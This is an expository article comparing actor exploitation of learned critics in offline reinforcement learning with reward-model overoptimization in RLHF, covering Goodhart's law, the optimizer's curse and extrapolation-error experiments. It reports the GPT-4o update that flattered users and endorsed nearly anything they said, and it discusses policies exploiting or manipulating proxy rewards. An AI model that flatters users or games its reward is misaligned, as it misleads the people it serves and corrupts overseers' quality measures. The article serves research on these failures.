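# Exploitation of learned critics in offline reinforcement learning compared with reward-model overoptimization

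## Critics, reward models and Goodhart's law

Reinforcement learning trains a program to choose actions that earn reward. When the reward arrives long after the action that earned it, or when people can recognize good work but cannot write a formula for it, researchers train a separate network to estimate how good an action is, and train the program to maximize that estimate. In offline reinforcement learning, an actor learns from a fixed set of records, such as the treatment histories of past patients, by maximizing a critic's estimate of future reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model learns by maximizing a reward model's estimate of how well people would like a response.

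Learned critics and reward models can fail in what looks like the same way. The actor learns to choose actions that the critic overrates, and the language model learns to produce text that the reward model overrates. In both cases, the score rises while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or drops. Remedies and measurements from either field should carry over to the other if the failure is the same, but they could mislead if the similarity is only superficial.

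### What a critic estimates

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the basic vocabulary with a thermostat example. The state *s* is the room's temperature, the action *a* is to turn the heater on or off, and the reward *r* is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state.

Heating a cold room earns nothing at first, so the immediate reward is a poor guide to whether switching the heater on was wise. Reinforcement learning therefore works with the return, the sum of all rewards from now on:

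r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. V(*s*) is the expected return from following policy π starting in state *s*. Q(*s*, *a*) is the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s* and following π afterward. A critic is a learned approximation to V or Q.

Training a critic does not require waiting for the whole return to come in, because Q obeys a recursion known as the Bellman equation:

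Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the action that π picks there, and E is the average over both. To get a training target from the right-hand side, the algorithm takes one recorded step, draws a′ from the policy, and computes r + γQ(s′, a′) using the critic's current estimate. If the reward is 1, γ is 0.9 and the estimate for the next step is 10, this Bellman target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, and training moves the critic's output for (s, a) towards 10. If the true value of the next step is only 5, the target is too high by 4.5. Training an estimate towards targets that contain the same estimate is called bootstrapping.

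This is sound in principle. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the classical result that repeatedly applying the exact recursion converges on the true Q. The usual versions with deep networks violate assumptions behind the convergence proofs, though they often converge in practice.

An actor-critic algorithm trains the actor and critic networks in a loop. The actor interacts with its environment for a while, and the program stores each step. The critic then takes some gradient steps towards its Bellman targets. Next, the program draws states from the store, samples the actor's own actions in those states, and adjusts the actor so that actions with above-average Q become more likely. Because these actions come from the actor rather than the store, the critic has to score actions that may appear nowhere in its data.

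Offline reinforcement learning uses the same training loop without letting the policy interact with the environment. A behavior policy, which may be a person, an older program or some unknown mixture, collects the dataset once, and nothing is added during training. This is useful in medicine, where no clinician would let a half-trained policy treat patients, but hospitals have records of what physicians did and how the patients fared. However, to do better than the physicians, an actor has to act differently from them, and the records are least informative about those different actions. Levine and colleagues describe the problem as answering "what if" questions with tools built for data that resemble the data they were trained on.

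### What a reward model estimates

RLHF addresses a different problem. Nobody has a formula for a good answer to an open question, and writing ideal answers by hand is slow, but choosing the better of two answers is much easier. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human judgements on the output of many language models. Asked who the South African president is, Flan-T5-XXL answered Jacob Zuma, while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The person comparing them preferred GPT-4's answer.

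In the standard RLHF recipe, developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on good demonstrations, then collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), whose recipe became the template, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning, according to Lambert. RLHF is now one part of a longer process that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

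The reward model is usually a pretrained language model with its output layer replaced by one that returns a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt *x* and a response *y*. To learn from comparisons, it needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The Bradley–Terry model supplies one. It sets the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to y₂ at

σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

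Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. The Bradley–Terry loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person made:

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

Minimizing the loss pushes the preferred response's score up relative to the other's. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. Liu and colleagues conclude that comparisons can identify relative rewards but not their absolute level.

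In the last stage the prompt plays the part of the state and the whole response plays the part of the action. There is normally no next state, since the response does not determine the next prompt, and no discounting. The language model, now the policy π, could simply maximize the average score. Liu and colleagues warn that it may then drift far from where it started and exploit weaknesses of the reward model instead of getting better. So the usual objective subtracts a penalty for drift:

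maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The reference policy π_ref is typically the fine-tuned model from the first stage. The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from π, of the logarithm of π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x). It is zero when the two policies agree. If every response the trained model gives is twice as likely as under the reference policy, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. The coefficient β determines how strongly the divergence is penalized, so a larger β keeps the model closer to π_ref and leaves less room to increase reward.

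### Goodhart's law

Lambert calls the reward model's score a proxy, which developers optimize because they cannot optimize what they care about. The economist Charles Goodhart described the problem with proxies in 1975, when he wrote about British monetary policy that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The popular version of his remark is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

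That slogan covers several mechanisms, which Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate into four:

- *Regressional*: selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for the noise in it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone.
- *Extremal*: selection pushes into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds, as when the wind blows harder than a wind gauge was built to measure.
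- *Causal*: the intervention itself breaks the link, as when somebody builds so many windmills on a windy site that they slow the wind.
- *Adversarial*: another agent with other goals exploits the metric, as in the (perhaps legendary) story of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) applied the scheme to reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and two of the variants can be illustrated with answer length. The extremal variant can occur if longer answers were better throughout the training comparisons, because the reward model may extend this pattern to lengths at which it fails. The causal variant can occur if informative answers tend to be both long and good, because padding then raises the score without adding information. They reserved the adversarial variant for policies that actively manipulate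 the proxy, and thought the models of 2022 were too weak to do this.

The extremal variant of Goodhart's law deserves the most attention for learned functions. In one form, which Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency, somebody fits a simplified relationship to the observed range and then selects outside that range. Their example is a low-degree polynomial whose missing terms are negligible in the data but large elsewhere. Critics and reward models are far more flexible than such a polynomial, but they are also fitted to a limited range of cases.

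### The argument

The case for treating the exploited critic and the exploited reward model as one failure rests on four premises.

1. The function that the policy maximizes is a learned estimate of value.
2. The errors of that estimate are larger where its training data are thin.
3. Maximization moves the policy towards inputs with positive errors, where the estimate is too high.
4. Nothing corrects those errors while the optimization runs.

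The conclusion is that the policy's true value falls short of its estimated value, and may decline as optimization goes on.

Parts of this comparison appear in both literatures. Levine and colleagues attribute the distribution shift in offline learning partly to the new states a new policy visits and partly to maximizing return itself. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) likewise treats training against a learned reward model as a distribution shift. Gao and colleagues define overoptimization for proxies from "static learned models" in general, with reward models as one example.

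Premise 1 leaves open what is being estimated. A critic estimates the return, which anyone could measure by running the policy. A reward model approximates people's choices, which may differ from what anyone wanted. Lambert, in *Lecture 9* of a course on RLHF, makes the stronger claim that over-optimization is a problem of measurement, not generalization. He points to an update of GPT-4o that OpenAI released on April 25, 2025 and began rolling back three days later because the model flattered users and endorsed nearly anything they said. Its training included a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which overpowered the other signals. A model that predicted those ratings perfectly might have produced the same flattery. If the ratings themselves were the cause, premise 2 does not help explain the flattery, because more data of the same kind would not have prevented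 it.

Premise 3 holds because the estimate is the sum of the true value and an error. An update can raise the estimate by raising either part, so some of the gain will usually be error, and how much is a statistical question.

Whether premise 4 holds depends on how training is set up. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an actor that tries an overrated action gets a lower reward than the critic predicted, and the critic's estimate falls. Offline, the critic keeps changing, but its targets include no new outcomes. In RLHF, a fixed reward model scores the new text that the language model writes throughout training, so the process is less interactive than it looks. Developers can make the premise less true by periodically collecting new comparisons and training a new reward model, as Gao and colleagues recommend.

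A policy can fall short of its estimated value and still improve, as when optimization lifts the estimated value from 10 to 20 and the true value from 10 to 14. For the true value to go down, the errors must behave worse than ordinary noise. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) makes this precise for a proxy that equals the goal plus a random discrepancy. If the discrepancy is normally distributed, Goodhart's law holds only in a weak form. If the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, then among the highest proxy scores, higher scores go with lower values of the goal.

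Decline is also far from universal. Karwowski and colleagues built thousands of small artificial worlds, such as grids and random decision processes, and optimized policies for one reward function (the proxy) while scoring them by another (the true reward). True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That share depends on how they drew the pairs of rewards, so it is weak evidence of how often a trained reward model will fail. Because their algorithm had exact access to the proxy, the declines came from optimizing the wrong reward and not from estimation error, which is a second reason to treat the two problems separately.

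The critic and the reward model fill the same place in the argument, but they differ in almost every particular:

| | Critic in offline reinforcement learning | Reward model in RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Input scored | A state and one action | A prompt and a whole response |
| Training signal | Recorded reward plus the critic's own discounted estimate for the next step | Human choices between pairs of responses |
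| Who maximizes it | The actor | The language model |
| What anchors the maximizer | Nothing in the basic loop; many offline methods add a pull towards the behavior policy | A KL penalty towards the reference policy |

The two anchors differ in how they relate to the training data. The behavior policy produced the critic's training data, so an actor that stays near that policy also stays close to the data. The reference policy need not have written any of the responses that people compared to train the reward model. In the PRISM example, Flan-T5-XXL and GPT-4 wrote those responses, and a developer could use the resulting reward model to train a third model. That model could stay close to its own reference policy and still write text unlike anything in the comparisons. Staying near the reference policy keeps a model close to the reward model's training data only when developers sample the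 compared responses from that policy.

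## Why picking the highest estimate picks errors

Premise 3 of the argument is that maximization moves a policy towards inputs that the estimate overrates. The same bias appears whenever someone picks the highest of several uncertain estimates, whether or not neural networks are involved. One example is the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

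### The optimizer's curse

An option's estimated value is U = V + X, where V is its true value and X is the error. The estimate is unbiased if X would average zero over many repetitions of the same analysis. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that a person who has an unbiased estimate for every option, and picks the option with the highest one, should still expect that option's true value to be lower than its estimate.

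Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof. Let *w* be the winner, the option with the highest estimate, and let *b* be the option that is truly best. Then

U(w) − V(w) ≥ U(w) − V(b) ≥ U(b) − V(b)

The left inequality holds because V(b) is at least as large as V(w), and the right one because U(w) is the highest estimate. The last expression is the error for b, which averages zero because the estimates are unbiased. The error for w is never smaller, so its average is at least zero. That average is strictly positive unless the same truly best option has the highest estimate every time.

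In the simplest case, three options are all worth zero, and the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is then the largest of the three errors, which averages 0.85. With two options it averages 0.56, and with ten 1.54. The overestimate shrinks when the true values lie further apart, because noise then changes the winner less often, but only slowly. For three options worth −1, 0 and 1, it still averages 0.54, even though the best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time. Smith and Winkler first printed this average as 0.22 and published a correction in 2007.

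Reinforcement learning researchers had met the effect earlier. Q-learning is a method that trains a critic towards the target r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum runs over all actions available in the next state. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that this maximum turns errors that average zero into a positive bias. If *n* actions are equally good and each estimate has an independent error spread evenly between −ε and ε, the target is too high by

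γε(n − 1)/(n + 1)

on average. With five actions, ε = 1 and γ = 0.9, that is 0.6. Thrun and Schwartz expected the bias to come close to this size in navigation, where many small movements lead to about equally good places, and to be near zero in games, where few moves are any good.

The errors do not have to be random. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) shows that if *m* equally good actions have errors that sum to zero and have an average square of C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). For example, if four of five actions have an error of +0.5 and the fifth has −2, the average square is 1 and the highest estimate is too high by exactly 0.5.

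They also illustrated how such errors arise. In each state, ten actions had the same true value. For each action, they fitted a polynomial to noise-free values at a set of states, leaving out a different pair of neighboring states each time. The polynomials were wrong mostly in the gaps, and the highest of the ten curves was above the true value almost everywhere. A more flexible polynomial, which passed through every sampled point, had larger errors between the points, and the maximum overestimated the true value by more. The maximum was picking up errors from places without data, where errors are largest according to premise 2.

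### How the largest error grows

Adding options makes the largest error larger, but slowly. Suppose K options have independent Gaussian errors with standard deviation σ. The chance that a given error exceeds some high level *t* is roughly e^(−t²/2σ²), so about K · e^(−t²/2σ²) of the errors exceed it. That number falls to one at

t = σ√(2 log K)

where log is the natural logarithm, and the largest error lies somewhat below this level.

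| Number of options K | Average largest error, in units of σ | √(2 log K) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 |

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that σ√(2 log K) is also the most that the winner's score can overstate its quality on average, apart from any error shared by all the options. This holds even if the errors are not independent, as long as their tails are no thicker than a Gaussian's.

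Even slow growth in the largest error can do harm when good options are rare. Suppose one option is worth 2, another 99 are worth nothing, and every estimate has an error with standard deviation 1. The good option scores 2 on average, but the highest-scoring worthless option averages about 2.5 and usually scores higher. Joo and Klabjan (2026) analyze this situation in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, for programs that solve mathematics problems by repeatedly keeping the highest-scoring partial solution. They derive a minimum probability that a dead end outranks every partial solution that could still lead to the right answer. They assume independent Gaussian noise because it is tractable, but real scoring errors are probably correlated between similar partial solutions.

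### A hundred options

The error in the highest estimate is usually smaller than the largest error among the options, because an estimate can also be high when the true value is high. Suppose 100 options have true values and errors that are all independent and Gaussian, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The estimates then have variance 1 + 1 = 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 100 standard Gaussian draws averages 2.51, so the highest estimate averages 2.51 × 1.41 ≈ 3.55.

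How much of that is real? True values and errors have the same distribution here, and only their sum decided the winner, so each contributes half on average. The winner is truly worth about 1.77, and the other 1.77 is error. Gao and colleagues give the general formula for independent Gaussian values and errors. With both means at zero, it is

E[V | U = u] = u · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

Picking the highest estimate was still a good idea. A random option is worth 0 on average and the truly best one 2.51, while the winner is worth about 70% as much as the best. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper about randomized experiments, distinguishes the overestimate of the winner's value (here 1.77) from regret, the gap in true value between the winner and the best option (here 0.73). The best correction depends on which of the two the decision-maker cares about.

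Suppose now that ten of the hundred options are unsupported, meaning nobody has data on them. Their true values are distributed as before, but their estimates are extrapolations with an error of standard deviation 3. These estimates have variance 1 + 9 = 10 and a standard deviation of about 3.16, so the highest of the ten is expected to be about 1.54 × 3.16 ≈ 4.87. By the formula, that option's expected true value is a tenth of its estimate, or about 0.49. The highest estimate among the other ninety is expected to be about 3.5, with an expected true value of about 1.75.

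An unsupported option has the highest estimate about three times in four. Averaged over many repetitions, the highest estimate is about 5.1, but the option it belongs to is worth just under 0.9. Without the ten unsupported options, the chosen option would be worth 1.75 on average, so including them halves the true value of the choice even though it raises the highest estimate by almost half.

### Shortfall and decline

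Selection alone makes the winner worth less than its estimate, both among the ninety well-measured options and among the full hundred. It takes much more than selection for true value to eventually decline as we push harder for a high estimate. The estimate U is the sum of the true value V and the error X, so true value can fall while the estimate rises only if the error rises by more than the estimate does.

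Gaussian errors never make expected true value fall as the score rises if they have the same spread for every option and are independent of true value. In the formula above, expected true value is a fixed positive share of the score. For any distribution of true values, it changes with the score at a rate of Var(V | U)/σ², which cannot be negative. Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall in their experiments and inferred that another kind of error was responsible. They mostly suspected the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, in which the reward model fails outside its training distribution.

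Unequal spreads are enough to cause a decline. Suppose a very large pool has the same spreads as the example and contains nine supported options for every unsupported one. The average true value at each score is then as follows.

| Score | Share of options at that score that are unsupported | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 0.48 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.92 |
| 3 | 23% | 1.22 |
| 4 | 55% | 1.12 |
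| 5 | 88% | 0.74 |
| 6 | 99% | 0.64 |

Within each group, a higher score still means a higher true value. The overall average true value peaks at a score of about 3.3 and then falls, because higher scores increasingly come from unsupported options, where each extra point of score adds only a tenth of a point of true value. Near a score of 6, almost all options are unsupported, and the average starts to rise slowly again.

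The difference between shortfall and decline matters for repairs. Smith and Winkler recommend replacing each estimate with the expected true value given that estimate, which in the Gaussian case means shrinking it towards the average. If all hundred options have the same error spread, the correction halves every estimate, which removes the shortfall but leaves the ranking unchanged. With ten unsupported options, those ten estimates shrink to a tenth and the other ninety to a half. The best unsupported option drops from 4.87 to 0.49, below the best supported one at 1.75, so the choice improves too. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply the probability distributions and, in particular, know which estimates are unsupported and how badly they err.

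Another repair is to choose with one set of estimates and evaluate the winner with a second, independent set. If the errors in the second set average zero, this removes the shortfall, but again the winner stays the same. The second estimate can still mislead if both sets are wrong in the same direction. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated a program that assigns refugees to cities so that as many as possible find work, and designed the simulation so that no assignment could do better than a random one. The usual method fits a model of who would find work where, picks the assignment with the highest predicted employment, and uses the model to estimate the improvement. The estimated gains were around 60%.

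Published estimates of the gains from real refugee matching range from 22% to 75%. The simulation shows that the method can report gains of that size when there are none, though it does not prove the published gains false. Evaluating policies with a model's predictions is also common. Of 55 papers in *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven policies, 53 did so. Bastani and colleagues also construct cases in which the false gain can be arbitrarily large, even though the model is accurate, stable and calibrated on past data and the policy is chosen on one half of the data and evaluated on the other. A small bias on past decisions can become a large one on the decisions that the optimizer selects.

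According to *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026), a decision-maker can take the value estimates of a calibrated predictor at face value. A predictor is calibrated if, among all cases that receive the same prediction, outcomes occur as often as predicted. This is consistent with the claim that picking the highest estimate picks errors, because a model can be calibrated over past assignments and badly wrong over the new ones. Calibration also doesn't guarantee usefulness, since a predictor that gives every case the overall average is calibrated but cannot rank the cases.

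### Errors common to all options

An error that is equal for all options does not affect the choice. Smith and Winkler's example has two equally good options, each with an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so on average the option with the higher estimate looks better than it is. If the errors always agree, both estimates are too high half the time and too low otherwise, so the chosen option's average error is zero. A shared error that is always positive would inflate the chosen option's estimate without changing which option is chosen.

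Premise 3 is therefore about differences in error between options. A critic that overrates every action in a state by 10 gives the actor nothing to exploit there, while one that is right on average and overrates a single action by 1 may. The same goes for a constant added to all of a reward model's scores for one prompt. (Errors that several reward models share are another matter, since these can still favor one response over another.)

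### Errors correlated with true value

So far errors have been independent of true value, which is unlikely in practice. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption for Gaussian variables. If true value has variance *a*, the error has variance *b* and their covariance is *c*, each extra point of score brings on average

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

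points of true value. In the original example *a* and *b* are both 1, and the result is one half for any correlation above −1. For the unsupported options *a* is 1 and *b* is 9, and correlation matters a great deal. At a correlation of −1/3 a higher score brings no true value at all. At −1/2 each extra point of score costs about 0.07 points of true value, because the worst options tend to have the most flattering errors.

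The expression is negative only if *c* is below −*a*, and a covariance can be that low only if *b* is larger than *a*. So with Gaussian variables, a decline can occur within a single group only if errors vary more than true values and tend to be higher for worse options. Majka and El-Mhamdi state their result for the case where true values vary more, where no decline can occur.

Negative correlation can also be harmless. When *c* equals −*b*, the expression is exactly 1 and there is no shortfall. Smith and Winkler's shrunken estimates meet this condition, and are too low for the best options and too high for the worst. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that score and true value can become almost uncorrelated among the top scorers even while true value keeps rising, and they call this the benign form of Goodhart's law.

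### Search by gradient

Training a policy is not much like drawing K options and keeping one. The policy moves in small steps, each in the direction that raises the estimate fastest. Let *g* be the gradient of true value at the current position and *h* the gradient of the error. A step of size η along g + h changes true value by about

η(|g|² + g·h)

and the error by about η(|h|² + g·h). If the two gradients are at right angles, g·h is zero and true value receives the share |g|²/(|g|² + |h|²) of the gain. This is the earlier formula with slopes in place of variances, and it gives a shortfall without a decline.

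The slopes make gradient search more dangerous in two ways. First, an estimate can be accurate to within 0.01 everywhere and still have a steep error slope, if the error fluctuates over short enough distances. Second, true value has a peak, where its slope *g* is zero but the error's slope *h* usually is not. Suppose true value is 2x − x² and the error is x, so the estimate is 3x − x². Starting from x = 0, gradient search first raises true value from 0 to its maximum of 1, at x = 1. The estimate is still rising there, so the search continues to x = 1.5, where true value has fallen to 0.75. The error rises at a constant rate throughout, but it keeps rising after true value peaks, so an optimizer that can reach the true peak is likely to overshoot it.

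The √(2 log K) ceiling does not automatically carry over either. Afrin and Shihab extend it to searches that choose each candidate based on earlier scores, but only if each new candidate's error, given the search history, still averages zero and has no thicker tails. A search that follows the slope of the error violates this condition because it moves toward candidates with positive error.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) used gradients to search for short texts that a reward model would score highly. The best one they found was so improbable under Llama 2-chat that random sampling would need around 10⁵⁸² draws to produce it. It scored only 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama 2-chat's ordinary output, so the search did not find an enormous error in this case.

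Gao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n, which draws *n* responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They used a gold score as a stand-in for true quality. At equal proxy scores, reinforcement learning at first had a larger gap between proxy and gold scores than best-of-n, but it later reached a higher peak gold score.

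## How an actor exploits its critic when the data are fixed

In the example of the hundred options, ten options without data were enough to halve the true value of the choice. An actor that learns from a fixed dataset makes such a choice in every state, and often most of the available actions have no data. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) gave the name extrapolation error to the unrealistic values that a critic assigns to state-action pairs missing from the dataset. They also showed that these errors can make an actor fail even when the data come from an expert.

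### Where extrapolation error comes from

Training the critic on a recorded step requires a value for the next state s′ and the action a′ the actor would choose there. Fujimoto and colleagues give three reasons this value can be wrong.

The simplest source of error is *absent data*. If the dataset has nothing close to (s′, a′), the network's value estimate there depends on how it generalizes and can be arbitrarily far off.

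*Model bias* arises when the same action can have different outcomes. Suppose a treatment cures half of all patients, but the only two patients in the records who received it were both cured. The critic will learn that the treatment always works, however long it trains on those records. Deterministic environments don't have this problem, because one record of an action shows its only possible outcome.

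*Training mismatch* can occur even with plenty of data. The critic's loss is an average over the records, so training makes the critic accurate mainly where records are common. If physicians gave a drug to one patient in a thousand, that choice has a thousandth of the weight in the loss, and even a large error in the critic's estimate of it barely raises the loss. An actor that prescribes the drug to everybody relies entirely on that estimate. Reweighting the loss to match the actor's choices helps only if the records include those choices.

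Extrapolation error can occur without a neural network or noisy data. Fujimoto and colleagues give an example with two states, A and B, and two actions, forward and back. Going forward from A earns a reward of 1 and leads to B, while going back from B earns nothing and leads to A. The best policy alternates between these two steps, which are the only ones in the dataset. With γ = 0.9, the value of going forward from A is 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26, and the value of going back from B is 0.9 × 5.26 ≈ 4.74.

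They applied a kernel method, which estimates an action's value by averaging over records of the same action in similar states. It gets both these numbers right. But with only one record per action, it also gives each action the same value in both states, so in B, forward appears to be worth 5.26 and back 4.74. The resulting policy always goes forward, gets stuck in B and earns nothing after its first step.

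### Three datasets for a hopping robot

Fujimoto and colleagues ran their main experiments on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward by hopping forward. They used DDPG, a standard actor-critic algorithm of the time, and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. In each experiment, a behavioral agent collected about a million steps of data, and an offline agent learned from those data without controlling the robot.

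| Dataset | How the behavioral agent collected it | What happened to the offline agent |
|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | It learned from scratch with a lot of random noise in its actions, and the experimenters kept every step | Poor performance, highly unstable value estimates |
| Concurrent | It learned from scratch with less noise, while the offline agent trained on the same growing store of data | Worse than the behavioral agent in every trial, diverging value estimates |
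| Imitation | It had already finished training and acted as an expert | Failed to learn, rapidly diverging value estimates |

The concurrent experiment is the most informative because it rules out many other explanations. Both agents used the same algorithm on the same data, differing only in their random starting weights and in whose actions were recorded in that data. The behavioral agent learned well, with stable value estimates. When its actor found an action that its critic overrated, it tried the action, and the result, which was worse than predicted, became training data. The offline actor could not try the actions its own critic overrated, so the shared data corrected that critic's mistakes only where the two agents happened to agree.

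In the imitation experiment, simple copying did best of all the methods that Fujimoto and colleagues tried. The offline actor had the same expert data but soon moved to actions that the expert never took, because the critic gave them higher values.

In a further experiment on the expert data, Fujimoto and colleagues varied how far the actor could stray from the data. They used a method that generates actions resembling the recorded ones and lets a second network shift each action by a limited amount. As they raised the limit, performance fell and the value estimates became less stable, as we would expect if distance from the data causes the damage.

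Good coverage can also eliminate the problem. Plain DDPG learned two toy tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-joint arm, from 5,000 steps of random behavior. These tasks are small enough for random actions to cover them.

These experiments don't measure the three causes separately. But Hopper's physics is deterministic, so model bias probably contributed little compared with absent data and training mismatch.

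### The actor as an adversary

DDPG's actor is a network with weights φ that turns each state into an action π_φ(s). Training adjusts φ to maximize the average of Q(s, π_φ(s)) over the recorded states. By the chain rule, the gradient of this average is

E[∇_φ π_φ(s) · ∇_a Q(s, a)], evaluated at a = π_φ(s)

The factor ∇_a Q points in the direction in which a small change to the action raises the critic's output fastest. The other factor converts this direction into a change in the actor's weights. The critic's weights stay fixed during the step.

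Attacks on image classifiers use nearly the same calculation. An attacker computes the gradient of a trained classifier's output with respect to the pixels, then shifts the pixels along it until the classifier confidently gives the wrong label. The altered image is called an adversarial input. In both cases, an optimizer holds a network's weights fixed and searches for an input that produces a high output, but training has constrained that output only on inputs like the training data.

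A basic actor has more freedom than most attackers, who usually make only changes too small for a person to notice. It can move anywhere in the range of possible actions and keep moving for hundreds of thousands of steps. But it is also constrained because a single network has to choose actions for all states, so it can most easily exploit errors that point the same way in many states. The critic also changes between the actor's steps, which limits the actor further.

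Expert data are especially risky because they include no large mistakes, so the critic can't learn from them how bad such mistakes are. Suppose an action is a number *a* between 0 and 1 with a true value of 1 − 4(*a* − 0.5)², so the best action is 0.5, with a value of 1. The expert always acts between 0.45 and 0.55, and the critic fits the line 1 + 0.2(*a* − 0.5) to the expert's results. Within the expert's range, the line is off by at most 0.02. But it slopes upward everywhere, so gradient steps move the actor to *a* = 1, where the estimate is 1.1 and the true value is 0.

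### Why more of the same data do not help

When an agent trains online, trying an overrated action corrects the critic, as happened with the behavioral agent in the concurrent experiment. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that the error can even be useful, because it leads the actor to explore actions it would otherwise ignore. Offline, an action missing from the dataset appears in no term of the critic's loss, so its estimate changes only as a side effect of training on other actions. The Bellman targets also spread the error to the estimates for recorded actions. As the overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it, "maximization selects the optimistic error, and bootstrapping then propagates it."

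Collecting more data may not stop the actor from exploiting the critic. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) trained the actor-critic algorithm SAC on expert data from HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The agent's actual returns were negative, while its value estimates were so large that the paper plots their logarithms. Adding more expert data did not close the gap. This distinguishes the problem from ordinary overfitting, which more data should reduce. More expert records make the critic more accurate about expert actions, but they provide no information about the actions the actor is moving towards.

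Kumar and colleagues also trained an unmodified actor-critic algorithm on data from a completely random policy, and it deteriorated much less than on data from more focused policies. A random policy gives every action the same probability, so no action lies outside its support. But it does not visit every state, and Fujimoto and colleagues warn that on harder tasks it usually reaches too few states for an algorithm to learn anything useful.

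The same failure occurs without an actor network. In *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019) compared several algorithms on nine Atari games, where the program picks the highest-valued of a small number of joystick moves. The behavior policy, a partly trained player that sometimes moved at random, supplied 10 million steps of data. Even the best of the standard Q-learning methods generally did worse than the behavior policy. Drops in performance coincided with diverging value estimates. For one algorithm, the estimates diverged downward, so extrapolation error does not always lead to overestimation.

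An earlier Atari study by Agarwal and colleagues had found the opposite, that standard algorithms could learn offline about as well as online. Their dataset was the entire training history of an agent, 50 million steps from a long series of changing policies. The benchmark paper attributes the difference in results to the diversity of this data. That is plausible given the HalfCheetah results, but the earlier dataset was also five times larger, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of diversity.

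### Is the critic the main bottleneck?

Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, argue that researchers blame the critic too much for failures in offline reinforcement learning. An agent can also fail because the actor's training makes poor use of a good critic, or because the agent meets unfamiliar states once deployed. To compare these explanations, they trained each critic without an actor, then trained an actor on the finished critic, and varied the amount of data for each stage separately. If more critic data improve the results and more actor data do not, the critic is the bottleneck. They ran 15,488 training runs across eight environments, three ways of training the critic and three ways of extracting a policy from it.

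In one study, the method used to extract the policy often mattered more than the method used to train the critic. One common extraction method, advantage-weighted regression, imitates recorded actions and gives more weight to those the critic rates highly. Another follows the critic's gradient, as DDPG does, but adds a term that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions. This gradient method did at least as well as weighted imitation in 15 of 16 settings. On a walking task with exploratory data, it scored about twice as high with both types of critic tested (191 against 99 with one, 193 against 94 with the other), while changing the critic shifted each method's score by 5 points or less.

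Park and colleagues report one clear exception, a task in which a four-legged robot has to cross a large maze and earns reward only at the goal. Every extraction method scored 0 with the simpler type of critic and between 12 and 24 with the better one.

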